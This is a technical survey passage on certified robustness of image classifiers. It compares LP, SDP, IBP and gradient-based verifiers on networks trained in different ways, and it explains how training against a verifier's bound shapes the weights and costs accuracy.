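Low certified accuracy can mean either that the network is weak or that the verifier's bound is loose. Researchers have separated these causes by running several verifiers on networks trained in different ways, including networks trained with a different relaxation from the verifier's or with none at all. In the first such tests, bounds that worked well on networks trained with them certified almost nothing on other networks, although attacks seldom succeeded against any of the networks.

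### Three networks and three bounds

The first cross-test compared an LP bound with a gradient bound, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, introduced for networks with one hidden layer. Take the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class, and add up the absolute values of its partial derivatives with respect to the inputs. Let G be the largest value of this sum anywhere. If each input value changes by at most ε, the difference between the scores falls by at most εG, so

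m(x′) ≥ m(x) − εG.

Finding G exactly is hard and resembles the MaxCut problem, so they compute an upper bound on it. The derivative of a ReLU is 0 or 1. They let each neuron's derivative take any value from 0 to 1, even in combinations that no input produces, and then relax the problem to a semidefinite program. This program bounds a slope, while the SDP verifier in the previous section bounds the margin itself. The slope bound depends only on the weights, so one calculation per pair of classes works for every image. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and each pair takes about ten minutes, so the calculation takes roughly eight hours per network.

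The paper compares a digit classifier trained to keep the gradient bound small with one of the same architecture, provided by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, that was trained against an LP bound. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the gradient bound failed to certify 35% of test images on the gradient-trained network and 93% on the LP-trained one. The LP bound failed on 26% of images on the LP-trained network and 99% on the gradient-trained one. PGD attacks caused errors on only 15% of images for the gradient-trained network and 22% for the LP-trained one. The paper describes both networks as "indeed robust", but at that point the evidence was only that attacks had failed, and the uncertified images might still have had adversarial examples that PGD missed.

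Later that year, Raghunathan and colleagues ruled this out for most of the images with the SDP verifier. They tested 1,000 digits at the same radius on three networks. Two were the gradient-trained and LP-trained designs, each with 500 hidden neurons in one layer. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. They trained it on a mixture of unaltered images and PGD examples with a radius of 0.3. None of the three was trained against the SDP verifier. The table gives the share of test images that each method failed to certify, with the PGD error for comparison.

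| | Gradient-trained | LP-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not certified by the LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Not certified by the gradient bound | 35% | 93% | does not apply |
| Not certified by the SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| PGD error | 15% | 18% | 9% |

The gradient bound does not apply to the third network because it has more than one hidden layer.

On the gradient-trained network, the SDP proved that 80% of the test images are robust, while the LP certified 3%. The LP therefore failed to certify robust images that make up at least 77% of the test set. On the adversarially trained network, it missed at least 82%, and the gradient bound missed at least 73% on the LP-trained network. These proofs cover the same weights, images and radius, so the low LP and gradient figures reflect a failure of provability to transfer between verifiers rather than a lack of robustness.

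The gradient-trained and LP-trained networks also have the same architecture and task, so the large difference between the LP's results on them, 97% and 22%, must come from the weights that training produced. The adversarially trained network is deeper, so its LP result is weaker evidence about the effect of training alone.

The SDP certified more images on each network than the bound that network was trained against. It reduced the uncertified share from 35% to 20% on the gradient-trained network, and from 22% to 20% on the LP-trained one. On the gradient-trained network, it also did better than an exact solver from Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake, which left 30% of images uncertified. An exact solver can certify fewer images than a relaxation when it runs out of time.

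All three networks are small and classify only handwritten digits. The experiment shows that a verifier can fail to detect most of the robustness of a network that was not trained against it, but it does not show how often this happens in larger networks.

### The same networks, measured again

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, tested all three networks, with the same weights, on 500 images using an LP and a new SDP solver. The table below gives the share of images certified for each year, so its 2018 figures are 100% minus those above.

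| Network | LP, 2018 | LP, 2020 | SDP, 2018 | SDP, 2020 | PGD accuracy, 2018 | PGD accuracy, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-trained | 3% | 39.5% | 80% | 85.2% | 85% | 86.4% |
| LP-trained | 78% | 79.4% | 80% | 80.2% | 82% | 81.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 0% | 26.6% | 82% | 91.0% | 91% | 93.4% |

The results for the LP-trained network hardly changed, but the LP did far better on the other two than it had in 2018. Dathathri and colleagues give no reason for this. The differences are much too large to come from testing 500 images instead of 1,000.

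For the adversarially trained network, tighter bounds on the hidden layers may be part of the explanation. The 2018 study used interval bounds. The 2020 paper mentions CROWN's bounds in one place and interval bounds in another, and reports that switching from intervals to CROWN raised the SDP's certified share on this network from 83.0% to 91.2%. Its main results give 91.0%, close to the CROWN figure. If the LP also started from CROWN's bounds, its triangles would have been narrower than in 2018. Tighter bounds can't explain the change on the gradient-trained network, because with a single hidden layer the interval bounds on the weighted sums are already exact.

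Another possible cause is the treatment of black and white pixels. A black pixel has the value 0, so a change of up to 0.1 in either direction includes negative values, which no image file contains. Clipping the box to valid pixel values halves the range of every black pixel, and most of a digit image is black. The formulas in the 2018 paper do not include this step. But Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, did clip the box, and their LP certified only 12.31% of images on a gradient-trained network of the same design, so clipping is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The label "LP" may add to the confusion, because some studies use it for the linear program solved to its optimum and others for a faster, looser bound derived from it.

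*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports an LP result of 42%. Including this result, the published LP results for this design range from 1% to 42%, and the SDP results range from 80% to 88%. The LP result is far below the SDP result in every measurement on this network, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The 2018 figures are near the extreme end, so anyone who cites them should also cite the later ones.

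### Larger networks trained without a verifier

Dathathri and colleagues were mainly interested in "verification-agnostic" networks, meaning networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. The standard SDP solver cannot handle the convolutional networks normally used for image classification, because its memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, it would need about 10 petabytes.

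The solver works on the dual problem, so it can stop early and still give a valid bound. Each step requires the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix. The solver estimates it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards once. It never stores the matrix, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. An estimated eigenvalue would not give a sound proof, so the solver computes the exact eigenvalue for the final bound. On one convolutional network, the exact computation took about five minutes, compared with a tenth of a second for the estimate.

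The table gives the share of 500 test images that each method certified, as well as the accuracy under PGD attack. The smaller convolutional network has about 10,000 neurons and 200,000 weights, and the larger has about 20,000 neurons and two million weights.

| Images and radius | Network and training | PGD accuracy | SDP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | Smaller, adversarial | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
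| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Smaller, half adversarial and half ordinary | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Larger, adversarial | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Larger, adversarial at 4.4/255 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

On the digit network, the LP certified 2 of 500 images and the SDP certified 439. The SDP also certified far more images than the LP on a small digit classifier with ordinary training, at a radius of 0.05, although that network was much less robust. Its PGD accuracy was 46.6%, and the SDP certified 28.0% of images while the LP certified 1.8%.

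These results were slow to compute. On one graphics processor, a query took up to 15 minutes for the small fully connected networks and up to three hours for the convolutional ones, though most finished sooner.

The SDP also became looser as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, the gap between PGD accuracy and SDP-certified accuracy was 13.4 percentage points for the smaller network in the table and 31.2 for the larger one with adversarial training at the usual radius. The two were trained slightly differently, but a purely adversarially trained version of the smaller network had a similar gap of 14.2 points. In preliminary experiments, Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap kept growing with network size. The smaller network has higher SDP-certified accuracy and the larger one has higher PGD accuracy, so either may be more robust, as with the two competition networks described earlier.

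The looseness seems to come mainly from the relaxation and only slightly from stopping the solver early. On ten digits, the SDP's optimal bound differed from the attack's result by an average of 0.80, in units of the class scores, and stopping early added another 0.10.

The same method also worked on a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image of a digit. The goal was to verify that small changes to the list could not spoil the reconstructed image. IBP verified half of the test images up to a radius of about 0.01, while the SDP verified half up to about 0.5.

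Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, found a similar pattern with ball-shaped perturbations. They used three networks that classify digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, from the study of the convex relaxation barrier described earlier. Their verifier reduces the SDP's large table of products to one with at most ten columns. The results table shows how many of 1,000 correctly classified images each method certified. α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to linear relaxation, had a limit of 300 seconds.

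| Training | Ball radius | Survived PGD | Low-rank SDP | α,β-CROWN | LP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 672 | 209 | 45 |
| Against an LP bound | 1.0 | 755 | 730 | 641 | 411 | 120 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 732 | 696 | 424 | 232 | 46 |

At these radii, similar numbers of images survive the attack on the three networks, and the low-rank SDP proves at least 95% of the surviving images robust on each. The LP certifies 54% of the surviving images on the LP-trained network, but only 27% on the adversarially trained one and 32% on the ordinary one. Even the LP-trained network is partly mismatched to this test, because its training used box-shaped perturbations.

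The LP in this comparison uses the tightest intermediate bounds available to it, so the adversarially trained network has at least 553 robust images that the best single-neuron LP cannot certify. The low-rank SDP took 47 seconds per image on a laptop and the LP took 8, so the extra time is easy to accept on a network this small.

### Why a bound is loose on the wrong network

Each of these bounds is tight only for weights that meet a particular condition. Training against one bound tends to produce weights that meet its condition, as the next section explains, but those weights may not meet the conditions for other bounds.

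The LP is exact when no ReLU is unstable, because the network is then a single linear function over the whole box. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, of the 500 hidden neurons in each network, a typical input made about 20% (100) unstable in the LP-trained network and about 75% (375) in the gradient-trained one.

The cost of an unstable neuron depends on how far its range extends on both sides of zero. The upper edge of the triangle is furthest above the ReLU at a = 0, where the gap is

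u|l| / (u + |l|).

For l = −1 and u = 1, the gap is 0.5. For l = −1 and u = 0.1, it is only 0.09, so a neuron that is almost always off loosens the bound only slightly.

In a network with one hidden layer, the margin over a given rival class is a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs plus a constant. The LP minimizes this sum. A neuron with a positive weight adds no error, because the LP sets its output on the lower edges of the triangle, which coincide with the ReLU. For a neuron with a negative weight c, the LP sets the output on the upper edge, which lowers the bound by at most |c| times the gap. The total error is at most the sum of these amounts over the unstable neurons with negative weights. With hundreds of unstable neurons, even small gaps can add up to more than the true margin.

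IBP needs weights that do not cancel one another. The example used earlier to introduce hBox showed this failure, and a variant of it shows why the weights matter. For x between −1 and 1, take

ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1).

Both neurons are always on, so the function always equals 1. Linear bounds find this exactly, while IBP returns the range −1 to 3.

Another network could ignore x and output the constant 1. Both networks compute the same function on this interval, so they are equally robust. If the output is the margin, IBP certifies the second network but not the first. Whether IBP can prove robustness therefore depends on the network's weights, even though robustness itself depends only on the function the network computes.

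More generally, when the hidden neurons stay on, each one provides a path from an input to an output, and that path contributes the product of its two weights. The input's true effect is the sum of these products, while IBP sums their absolute values. The two sums agree in size only if all the products have the same sign. In the example, the products are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 2, so IBP returns the correct centre, 1, with a radius of 2.

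The gradient bound requires a small gradient over the whole input space, including places far from any real image. Suppose a network has one input and a margin of 1 − 10 × ReLU(x − 5), and x may lie between −1 and 1. The ReLU is always off in this range, so the margin is always 1, and both IBP and the LP compute this exactly. The gradient bound allows for a slope of 10, because the ReLU turns on when x > 5. It subtracts 10 from the margin of 1 at x = 0, which gives a lower bound of −9.

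The order is reversed for the two-neuron example in the previous section, where the margin was 2.7 − z₁ − z₂ and the LP's lower bound was −0.3. In that example G is 2, and its semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. At the centre of the box both ReLU outputs are 0 and the margin is 2.7, so the gradient bound is about 0.29. This is positive, so it certifies the network, while the LP's bound does not. Neither bound is tighter in general, so each failed, as might be expected, on the network trained against the other.

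Adversarial training doesn't aim at any of these conditions, but it can produce them as a side effect. It reduces the loss on inputs that an attack finds, and that loss doesn't directly penalize unstable ReLUs or weights that cancel. Dathathri and colleagues trained the smaller CIFAR-10 network adversarially, without a verifier, at two radii and certified both versions at 2/255. After training at 2.2/255, the LP certified 5.8% of images and the SDP 39.6%. After training at 4.4/255, the LP certified 38.9% and the SDP 40.0%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 68.7% to 56.4%. The SDP figures come from 100 images and the LP figures from 1,000, but the LP's improvement is too large for this difference to matter. The LP probably improved because training at the larger radius left fewer unstable ReLUs at 2/255.

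Certifying beyond the training radius has the opposite effect. Maleki and colleagues trained a digit classifier at 0.1 with CROWN-IBP, which combines two of the bounds in the previous section. At 0.1, their verifier certified 94.33% of 300 images, and PGD accuracy was 94.67%. At 0.15, it certified 8.00%, and PGD accuracy was 32.00%. A wider box can make more ReLUs unstable, which loosens the bound, and the gap between the certified share and PGD accuracy grew from less than one percentage point to 24. But the fall in PGD accuracy shows that most of the drop in certified images occurred because the network was much less robust at the larger radius.

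### Finding out why a certificate fails

Someone with a low certified accuracy can look for the cause in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Compare with an attack.** Run PGD on every uncertified image that the network classifies correctly, and set aside those for which it finds an adversarial example. The images that survive remain undecided. A weak attack makes this group too large, so it is worth using several random starting points and more than one loss function. In their earlier paper, Raghunathan and colleagues used five restarts and found that PGD worked poorly with the hinge loss, even on networks trained with that loss, so they attacked with cross-entropy instead.

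2. **Count the unstable ReLUs.** Do this layer by layer for some of the undecided images. A large count suggests that a linear relaxation is loose. The count treats all neurons alike, so a better measure multiplies the width of each unstable neuron's range by its influence on the margin, as Maleki and colleagues do to choose which neurons deserve extra constraints. If the unstable neurons are mostly in the later layers, the bounds on the earlier layers may be at fault, and computing them again with CROWN instead of intervals may help. If the verifier is IBP and few neurons are unstable, cancellation is the more likely cause, and a linear bound should show a clear improvement.

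3. **Try a tighter verifier.** A sample of undecided images is enough for this. If the tighter verifier certifies an image, the first verifier's bound was too loose there. If it fails as well, the cause is still unknown. The full SDP is not the only option. Maleki and colleagues' verifier keeps only a few selected products of neuron values and links them with small constraints. On the gradient-trained digit classifier, it certified 52.31% of images in about 19 seconds each. Their LP certified 12.31%, and the full SDP certified 86.15% in about five and a half hours per image.

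4. **Inspect the margins.** For each remaining image, compare the smallest margin that the attack found with the verifier's lower bound. If the attack's margin is large and the lower bound is far below zero, the bound is probably loose. If the attack's margin is close to zero, the image may well have an adversarial example that PGD missed, and even a fairly tight verifier may fail on it. Raghunathan and colleagues found an average PGD margin of 4.5 on images that the SDP certified and 1.2 on those that it did not.

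Their results for the gradient-trained network are an example. The LP failed to certify 97% of the images, but PGD caused errors on only 15%, which left 82% undecided. About three-quarters of the hidden neurons were unstable on a typical image, which suggested that the LP bound was loose. The SDP then certified 80% of the images, confirming that the LP bound was loose for nearly all of the undecided ones. About 5% of the test set remained undecided, with neither an adversarial example from PGD nor a proof from the SDP. Many of the images that the SDP could not certify had very small margins, so a stronger attack would be a sensible next test, followed by branch and bound on any that survive.

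## Training a network against a verifier's bound

Certified training computes a verifier's bound for each training input and includes it in the loss, the number that training reduces, so the weights change to improve the bound. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst input that an attack finds, but the attack may miss worse ones. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search found another version within the same radius that the network classified as a 2. A loss based on a sound bound accounts for every version within the radius, including the one the attack missed.

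### One training step

Gowal and colleagues used IBP for the bound. For a training image whose correct class is y, one step goes as follows:

1. Run the box of radius ε around the image through the network with IBP. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the score of each class.
2. Make a list of worst-case scores, with the lower bound for class y and the upper bound for every other class.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of these scores, ln(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. This is the standard classification loss, and it is small when the correct class scores far above the others.
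4. Compute the cross-entropy for the unaltered image as well, and mix the two losses.
5. Differentiate the mixed loss with respect to every weight, and change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

The mixed loss is

L = κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the correct class scores between 2 and 4 on the box, a second class scores between 0 and 3, and a third scores between −1 and 1. The worst-case scores are 2, 3 and 1, and their cross-entropy is ln(1 + e + e⁻¹), or 1.41. If the unaltered image scores 3, 1.5 and 0, the ordinary loss is 0.24. With κ = ½, the mixed loss is 0.82.

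Cross-entropy rises when a wrong class's score increases relative to the correct class's, so the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on any input in the box. If the worst-case loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, every exponential in the sum is below 1. Every wrong class then scores below the correct one throughout the box, and IBP certifies the image.

In practice, Gowal and colleagues bound score differences directly by folding the subtraction into the last layer, as described earlier. On their smallest digit network at a radius of 0.4, this lowered the error that IBP could guarantee by 3.88 percentage points. Using cross-entropy instead of a separate penalty for each wrong class lowered it by 4.42 points, and making both changes lowered it by 5.15 points.

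The last step is possible because the bounds consist of additions, multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, which ordinary training software can differentiate. In IBP, the radius of the next interval is r′ = |W| r, so a small increase in a weight's size increases that radius by the same amount times the incoming radius. The part of the gradient that comes from the radius therefore shrinks every weight, most strongly where the incoming interval is wide. The ordinary loss and the centres of the intervals counteract this shrinkage for the weights that classification needs.

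### Raising the radius gradually

Training that starts at the full radius fails. On digits at a radius of 0.4, none of the networks Gowal and colleagues trained this way exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score for answering "1" on every test image. Gowal and colleagues instead start with ordinary training (ε = 0 and κ = 1). After a short warm-up, they raise ε linearly to its final value and lower κ to ½ or 0 over the same steps.

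For digits, training takes 60,000 steps, including 2,000 for the warm-up and 10,000 for the rise. For CIFAR-10, it takes 100,000 steps, including 5,000 for the warm-up and 50,000 for the rise. At 1,600 images per step, the CIFAR-10 run lasts 3,200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The final training radius can exceed the radius to be certified. It was 10% larger for CIFAR-10, and the digit network certified at a radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

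Training with IBP is fast. On one graphics processor, an epoch for the smallest digit network took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with adversarial training that used seven PGD steps. LP-based training took two minutes per epoch, even with random projections to save time.

IBP training was slow because it needed many epochs. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced this need to two problems.

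In an untrained network, the bounds widen rapidly from layer to layer. The width of a weighted sum's interval is the sum of the n input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, and a ReLU then halves the width on average. Each layer therefore multiplies the average width by (n/2) × E|w|, where E|w| is the average absolute value of a weight. With Xavier initialisation, a common way to set random starting weights, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues make the factor exactly 1 by drawing the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n.

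IBP training also turns too many neurons off. A neuron that is off across the whole box has an output interval of width zero, which tightens the bounds on later layers. But a neuron that is off for every image contributes nothing, and it receives no gradient that could turn it on again. To counter this, Shi and colleagues apply batch normalisation after every layer, which rescales the weighted sums to a steady average and spread. They also add two terms to the loss while ε is rising. One penalises layers whose intervals are much wider than the input's, and the other penalises layers in which the always-off neurons far outweigh the always-on ones, or the reverse.

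On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues' best network had a verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) of 65.03% after 160 epochs. Gowal and colleagues' network had a verified error of 68.44% after 3,200 epochs, also using IBP as the verifier. Shi and colleagues estimate the training time at 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 45 processor-hours for the longer schedule. Batch normalisation accounts for much of the gain. Over five runs, adding it to every layer lowered the average verified error from 69.43% to 67.01%. Adding only the new initialisation to this raised the error slightly, to 67.63%, but adding both the initialisation and the two loss terms lowered it to 65.58%.

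### Earlier bounds in the loss

By 2018 several groups had trained networks against a bound. Raghunathan and colleagues used the gradient bound from the previous section. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used the dual of the triangle LP and computed one of its solutions with a formula instead of running a solver. Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev took boxes and zonotopes from program analysis and made the whole calculation differentiable. According to Shi and colleagues, they were the first to train a certifiably robust network with intervals. Gowal and colleagues then changed the loss, folded in the last layer and added the schedule.

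Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, trained a second network to produce the bound. Their method writes the classifier as a chain of equations, one per layer, and lets the values in each layer vary freely within their intervals. It maximises the quantity to be bounded plus, for each equation, a multiplier times the amount by which the values violate it. A real run of the classifier satisfies every equation, so its added terms are zero. The maximum over all the values is therefore a valid upper bound, whatever the multipliers are.

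Poor multipliers make this bound loose but never unsound, so an approximate method can choose them. Dvijotham and colleagues used a second network to compute them from the classifier's neuron values and the correct class, which avoids solving an optimisation problem for every training image. They trained the two networks together to reduce the same loss, and believed that their verified results on CIFAR-10 were the first useful ones.

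### How training fits the weights to one verifier

One adjustable weight is enough to show the effect. For x between −1 and 1, let the margin be

ReLU(x + 2) − a ReLU(x + 1),

and let training change only a, which starts at 1 and may fall as far as 0. At a = 1 this is the cancellation example from the previous section. Both ReLUs are always on, so the margin equals (1 − a)x + 2 − a. Its lowest value is 1, at x = −1, for every a in this range, and linear bounds find this value exactly. IBP takes the lowest value of the first term, 1, and subtracts the highest value of the second, 2a, which gives 1 − 2a. In the table, the losses are the worst-case cross-entropy for two classes.

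| a | True minimum | Linear bound | IBP bound | Loss with linear bound | Loss with IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With the linear bound, the worst-case loss does not depend on a, so its gradient with respect to a is zero and training leaves a at 1. The resulting network is robust, and linear bounds certify it, but IBP does not. With the IBP bound, a smaller a gives a lower loss, so training shrinks a, and IBP certifies the network once a drops below 0.5.

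This process has changed the function without improving its worst-case margin. At a = 1 the output is 1 everywhere. At a = 0.5 it rises from 1 to 2 across the interval, and at a = 0 it rises from 1 to 3. If the task needed the flat output, obtaining the IBP certificate has reduced accuracy. A network with more adjustable weights could sometimes avoid this loss, here by producing the constant 1 directly.

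Linear training acts on unstable ReLUs instead. In the earlier two-neuron example with the margin 2.7 − z₁ − z₂, subtracting an adjustable offset b from both weighted sums gives z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − b). For b between 0 and 2, the true minimum is 0.7 + b and the LP bound is −0.3 + 1.5b. Raising b improves the bound faster than the true margin because it also moves both neurons closer to being always off, which reduces the slack in their triangles. The LP certifies the network once b exceeds 0.2. Here too, the bound improves because the network changes, since a larger b reduces the neurons' response to the input.

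### How close IBP comes to an exact solver

On networks trained with IBP, the simplest verifier certifies nearly as many images as an exact solver. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried an LP if the solver ran out of time, and counted the image as an error if both failed. The table gives verified error. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Images and radius | IBP | Exact solver |
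|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST digits, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST digits, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

For digits at radius 0.3, the exact solver's verified error is only 0.16 percentage points lower than IBP's. On CIFAR-10, it is 0.48 points lower at 8/255 and 5.90 points lower at 2/255. Time-outs at 8/255 cannot explain this difference. PGD caused errors on 65.23% of the images at that radius, so even a solver that never timed out could have improved on IBP by at most 3.21 points.

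This is probably because training with a small radius ε penalizes cancelling weights less. IBP computes all its radii from ε, so when ε is small, these weights widen the output interval only a little, and training can keep them where they help classification.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements that fit this explanation. It divides the radius of the smallest box that contains the network's real outputs by the radius of the box that IBP computes, so a ratio of 1 means that IBP's box is as small as possible. For ReLU networks, it estimates the ratio by fixing each ReLU in its state at the input image. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, the ratio was 0.803 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 0.977 at 8/255. By this estimate, IBP's intervals were about 25% too wide at 2/255 and 2% too wide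 at 8/255. After adversarial training, the ratios were 0.001 and 0.007, so the intervals were more than a hundred times too wide.

The digit results follow the same pattern. Gowal and colleagues trained the network they tested at 0.1 with a radius of 0.2, and its gap is 0.69 points. The other three rows use a training radius of 0.4, and their gaps are at most 0.16 points.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

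IBP training considerably reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions, with Shi and colleagues' improvements included. The table's three middle columns show accuracy on unaltered images, and the last shows the IBP-trained network's certified accuracy under a branch-and-bound verifier. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

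| Images and radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IBP training | Certified, IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 26.77% | 19.82% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP training lowers accuracy by almost 24 percentage points and adversarial training by fewer than 3. The benchmark reports a certified accuracy of about zero for the adversarially trained networks, but this figure is based on only ten images per network, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified 72.41% of the images correctly and the IBP-trained one 56.10%. IBP training may therefore have produced a network that is less robust than the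 adversarially trained one but easier to certify.

In their study of tightness, Mao and colleagues attribute the loss to over-regularisation, meaning that IBP training restricts the weights too much for the task. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, IBP avoids the cancellation error described earlier only if, for every input-output pair, no two connecting paths have weight products of opposite signs.

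This condition limits which functions the network can compute. In a network with two inputs, two outputs and no zero weights, each input has a positive or negative effect on each output, which gives four signs. Along the paths through any one hidden neuron, each weight appears twice in the product of the four effects, so the product must be positive. The outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have three positive effects and one negative, so no such network can compute both and keep IBP exact. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, or 199 out of 10,000 for d = 100.

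Setting weights to zero can avoid the conflict, for example by making a hidden neuron depend on x₁ alone. But such a neuron computes a simpler function, so the network needs more of them. Gowal and colleagues found extremely sparse filters in the first layer of their IBP-trained digit networks and concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity.

Random starting weights are far from meeting the condition. With d hidden neurons, the sum of d products with random signs grows like √d, while the sum of their sizes grows like d. The ratio therefore starts at about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. Mao and colleagues proved for networks without ReLUs, under some conditions on the gradients, that the part of the IBP loss due to the perturbation never lowers the ratio.

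A wider network can accommodate these restrictions better, but the gain is small. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18%, and ordinary accuracy from 67.93% to 68.06%. Adding layers beyond seven lowered the share of images that IBP certified, even on the training set. Some of the restriction also appears to be unnecessary, because training with losses that mix IBP with an attack (covered in a later section) yields more certified images at much lower tightness.

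Dead neurons are a less convincing explanation for the loss of accuracy. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, two later training methods turned off more neurons than IBP training did on handwritten digits at a perturbation radius of 0.1, yet their networks had higher ordinary and certified accuracy.

### Training for an exact solver

An exact solver handles cancelling weights correctly, but unstable ReLUs slow it down. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, relied on adversarial training for robustness and changed the network in other ways so that it was easier to verify.

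The first step was to reduce the number of nonzero weights. For a digit network trained only with adversarial training, the solver proved 19% of a sample of 100 images robust at a radius of 0.1, with an hour allowed per image. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights raised this to 82.17%, measured on the full test set with two minutes per image. Setting the smallest weights to zero as well raised it to 89.13%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%.

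To reduce unstable ReLUs, they added a term for each neuron,

−tanh(1 + u × l),

where l and u are its interval bounds. The product u × l is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. For l = −2 and u = 2 the term is about 1, and for l = 1 and u = 2 it is about −1, so reducing the loss pushes neurons towards stability. The intervals are too wide, so the term also penalises some neurons that are really stable, but it misses none that are unstable.

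With this term, the solver proved 94.33% of the digit images robust, taking an average of half a second per image. For the best network trained without it, the solver proved 91.58% robust and averaged 6.4 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the solver proved 45.93% of images robust at 2/255 and 20.27% at 8/255 for networks trained with the term.

Stable ReLUs also tighten linear relaxations, so this training ties a network less closely to one verifier than IBP training does. But it does not make IBP reliable, since IBP fails in the worked example with a = 1 even though both ReLUs are stable. IBP training does help exact solvers. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, networks trained with IBP on digits at 0.1 had about a third as many unstable neurons as those trained with a strong form of adversarial training.

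Xiao and colleagues' term depends on bounds for one radius, and its benefit can shrink at other radii. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the bounds with a comparison between two inputs. The method searches the box for an altered image whose neuron values differ most from those of the original, and adds a penalty for the difference. It measures the difference in each hidden layer by the angle between the two lists of weighted sums, because a count of neurons that switch state has no useful gradient.

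Liu and colleagues trained a large digit-classification network at a radius of 0.3 and gave α,β-CROWN two minutes per image. At a test radius of 0.2, α,β-CROWN certified 46.3% of 1,000 images on this network, compared with 1.5% on a network trained with Xiao and colleagues' term and 0.2% on an adversarially trained one, although about 96% of the images survived PGD on all three. At a test radius of 0.3, it certified no images on any of the networks, even though about half of the neurons in Liu and colleagues' network were stable.

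Using both penalties raised the share at radius 0.3 to 38.9%, and to 79.4% on a smaller network. IBP training reached 93.80% at the same radius in the benchmark above. The architectures and verifiers differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that training for stability works less well than IBP training for large perturbations.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) replaces some ReLUs with straight lines, which are never unstable. For each unstable ReLU that remains, it adds a penalty of 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), where s = u/(u − l) is the slope of the triangle's upper edge. The penalty is 1 at a slope of 1 and about 0.04 at a slope of 0, so it pushes neurons towards being always off rather than always on.

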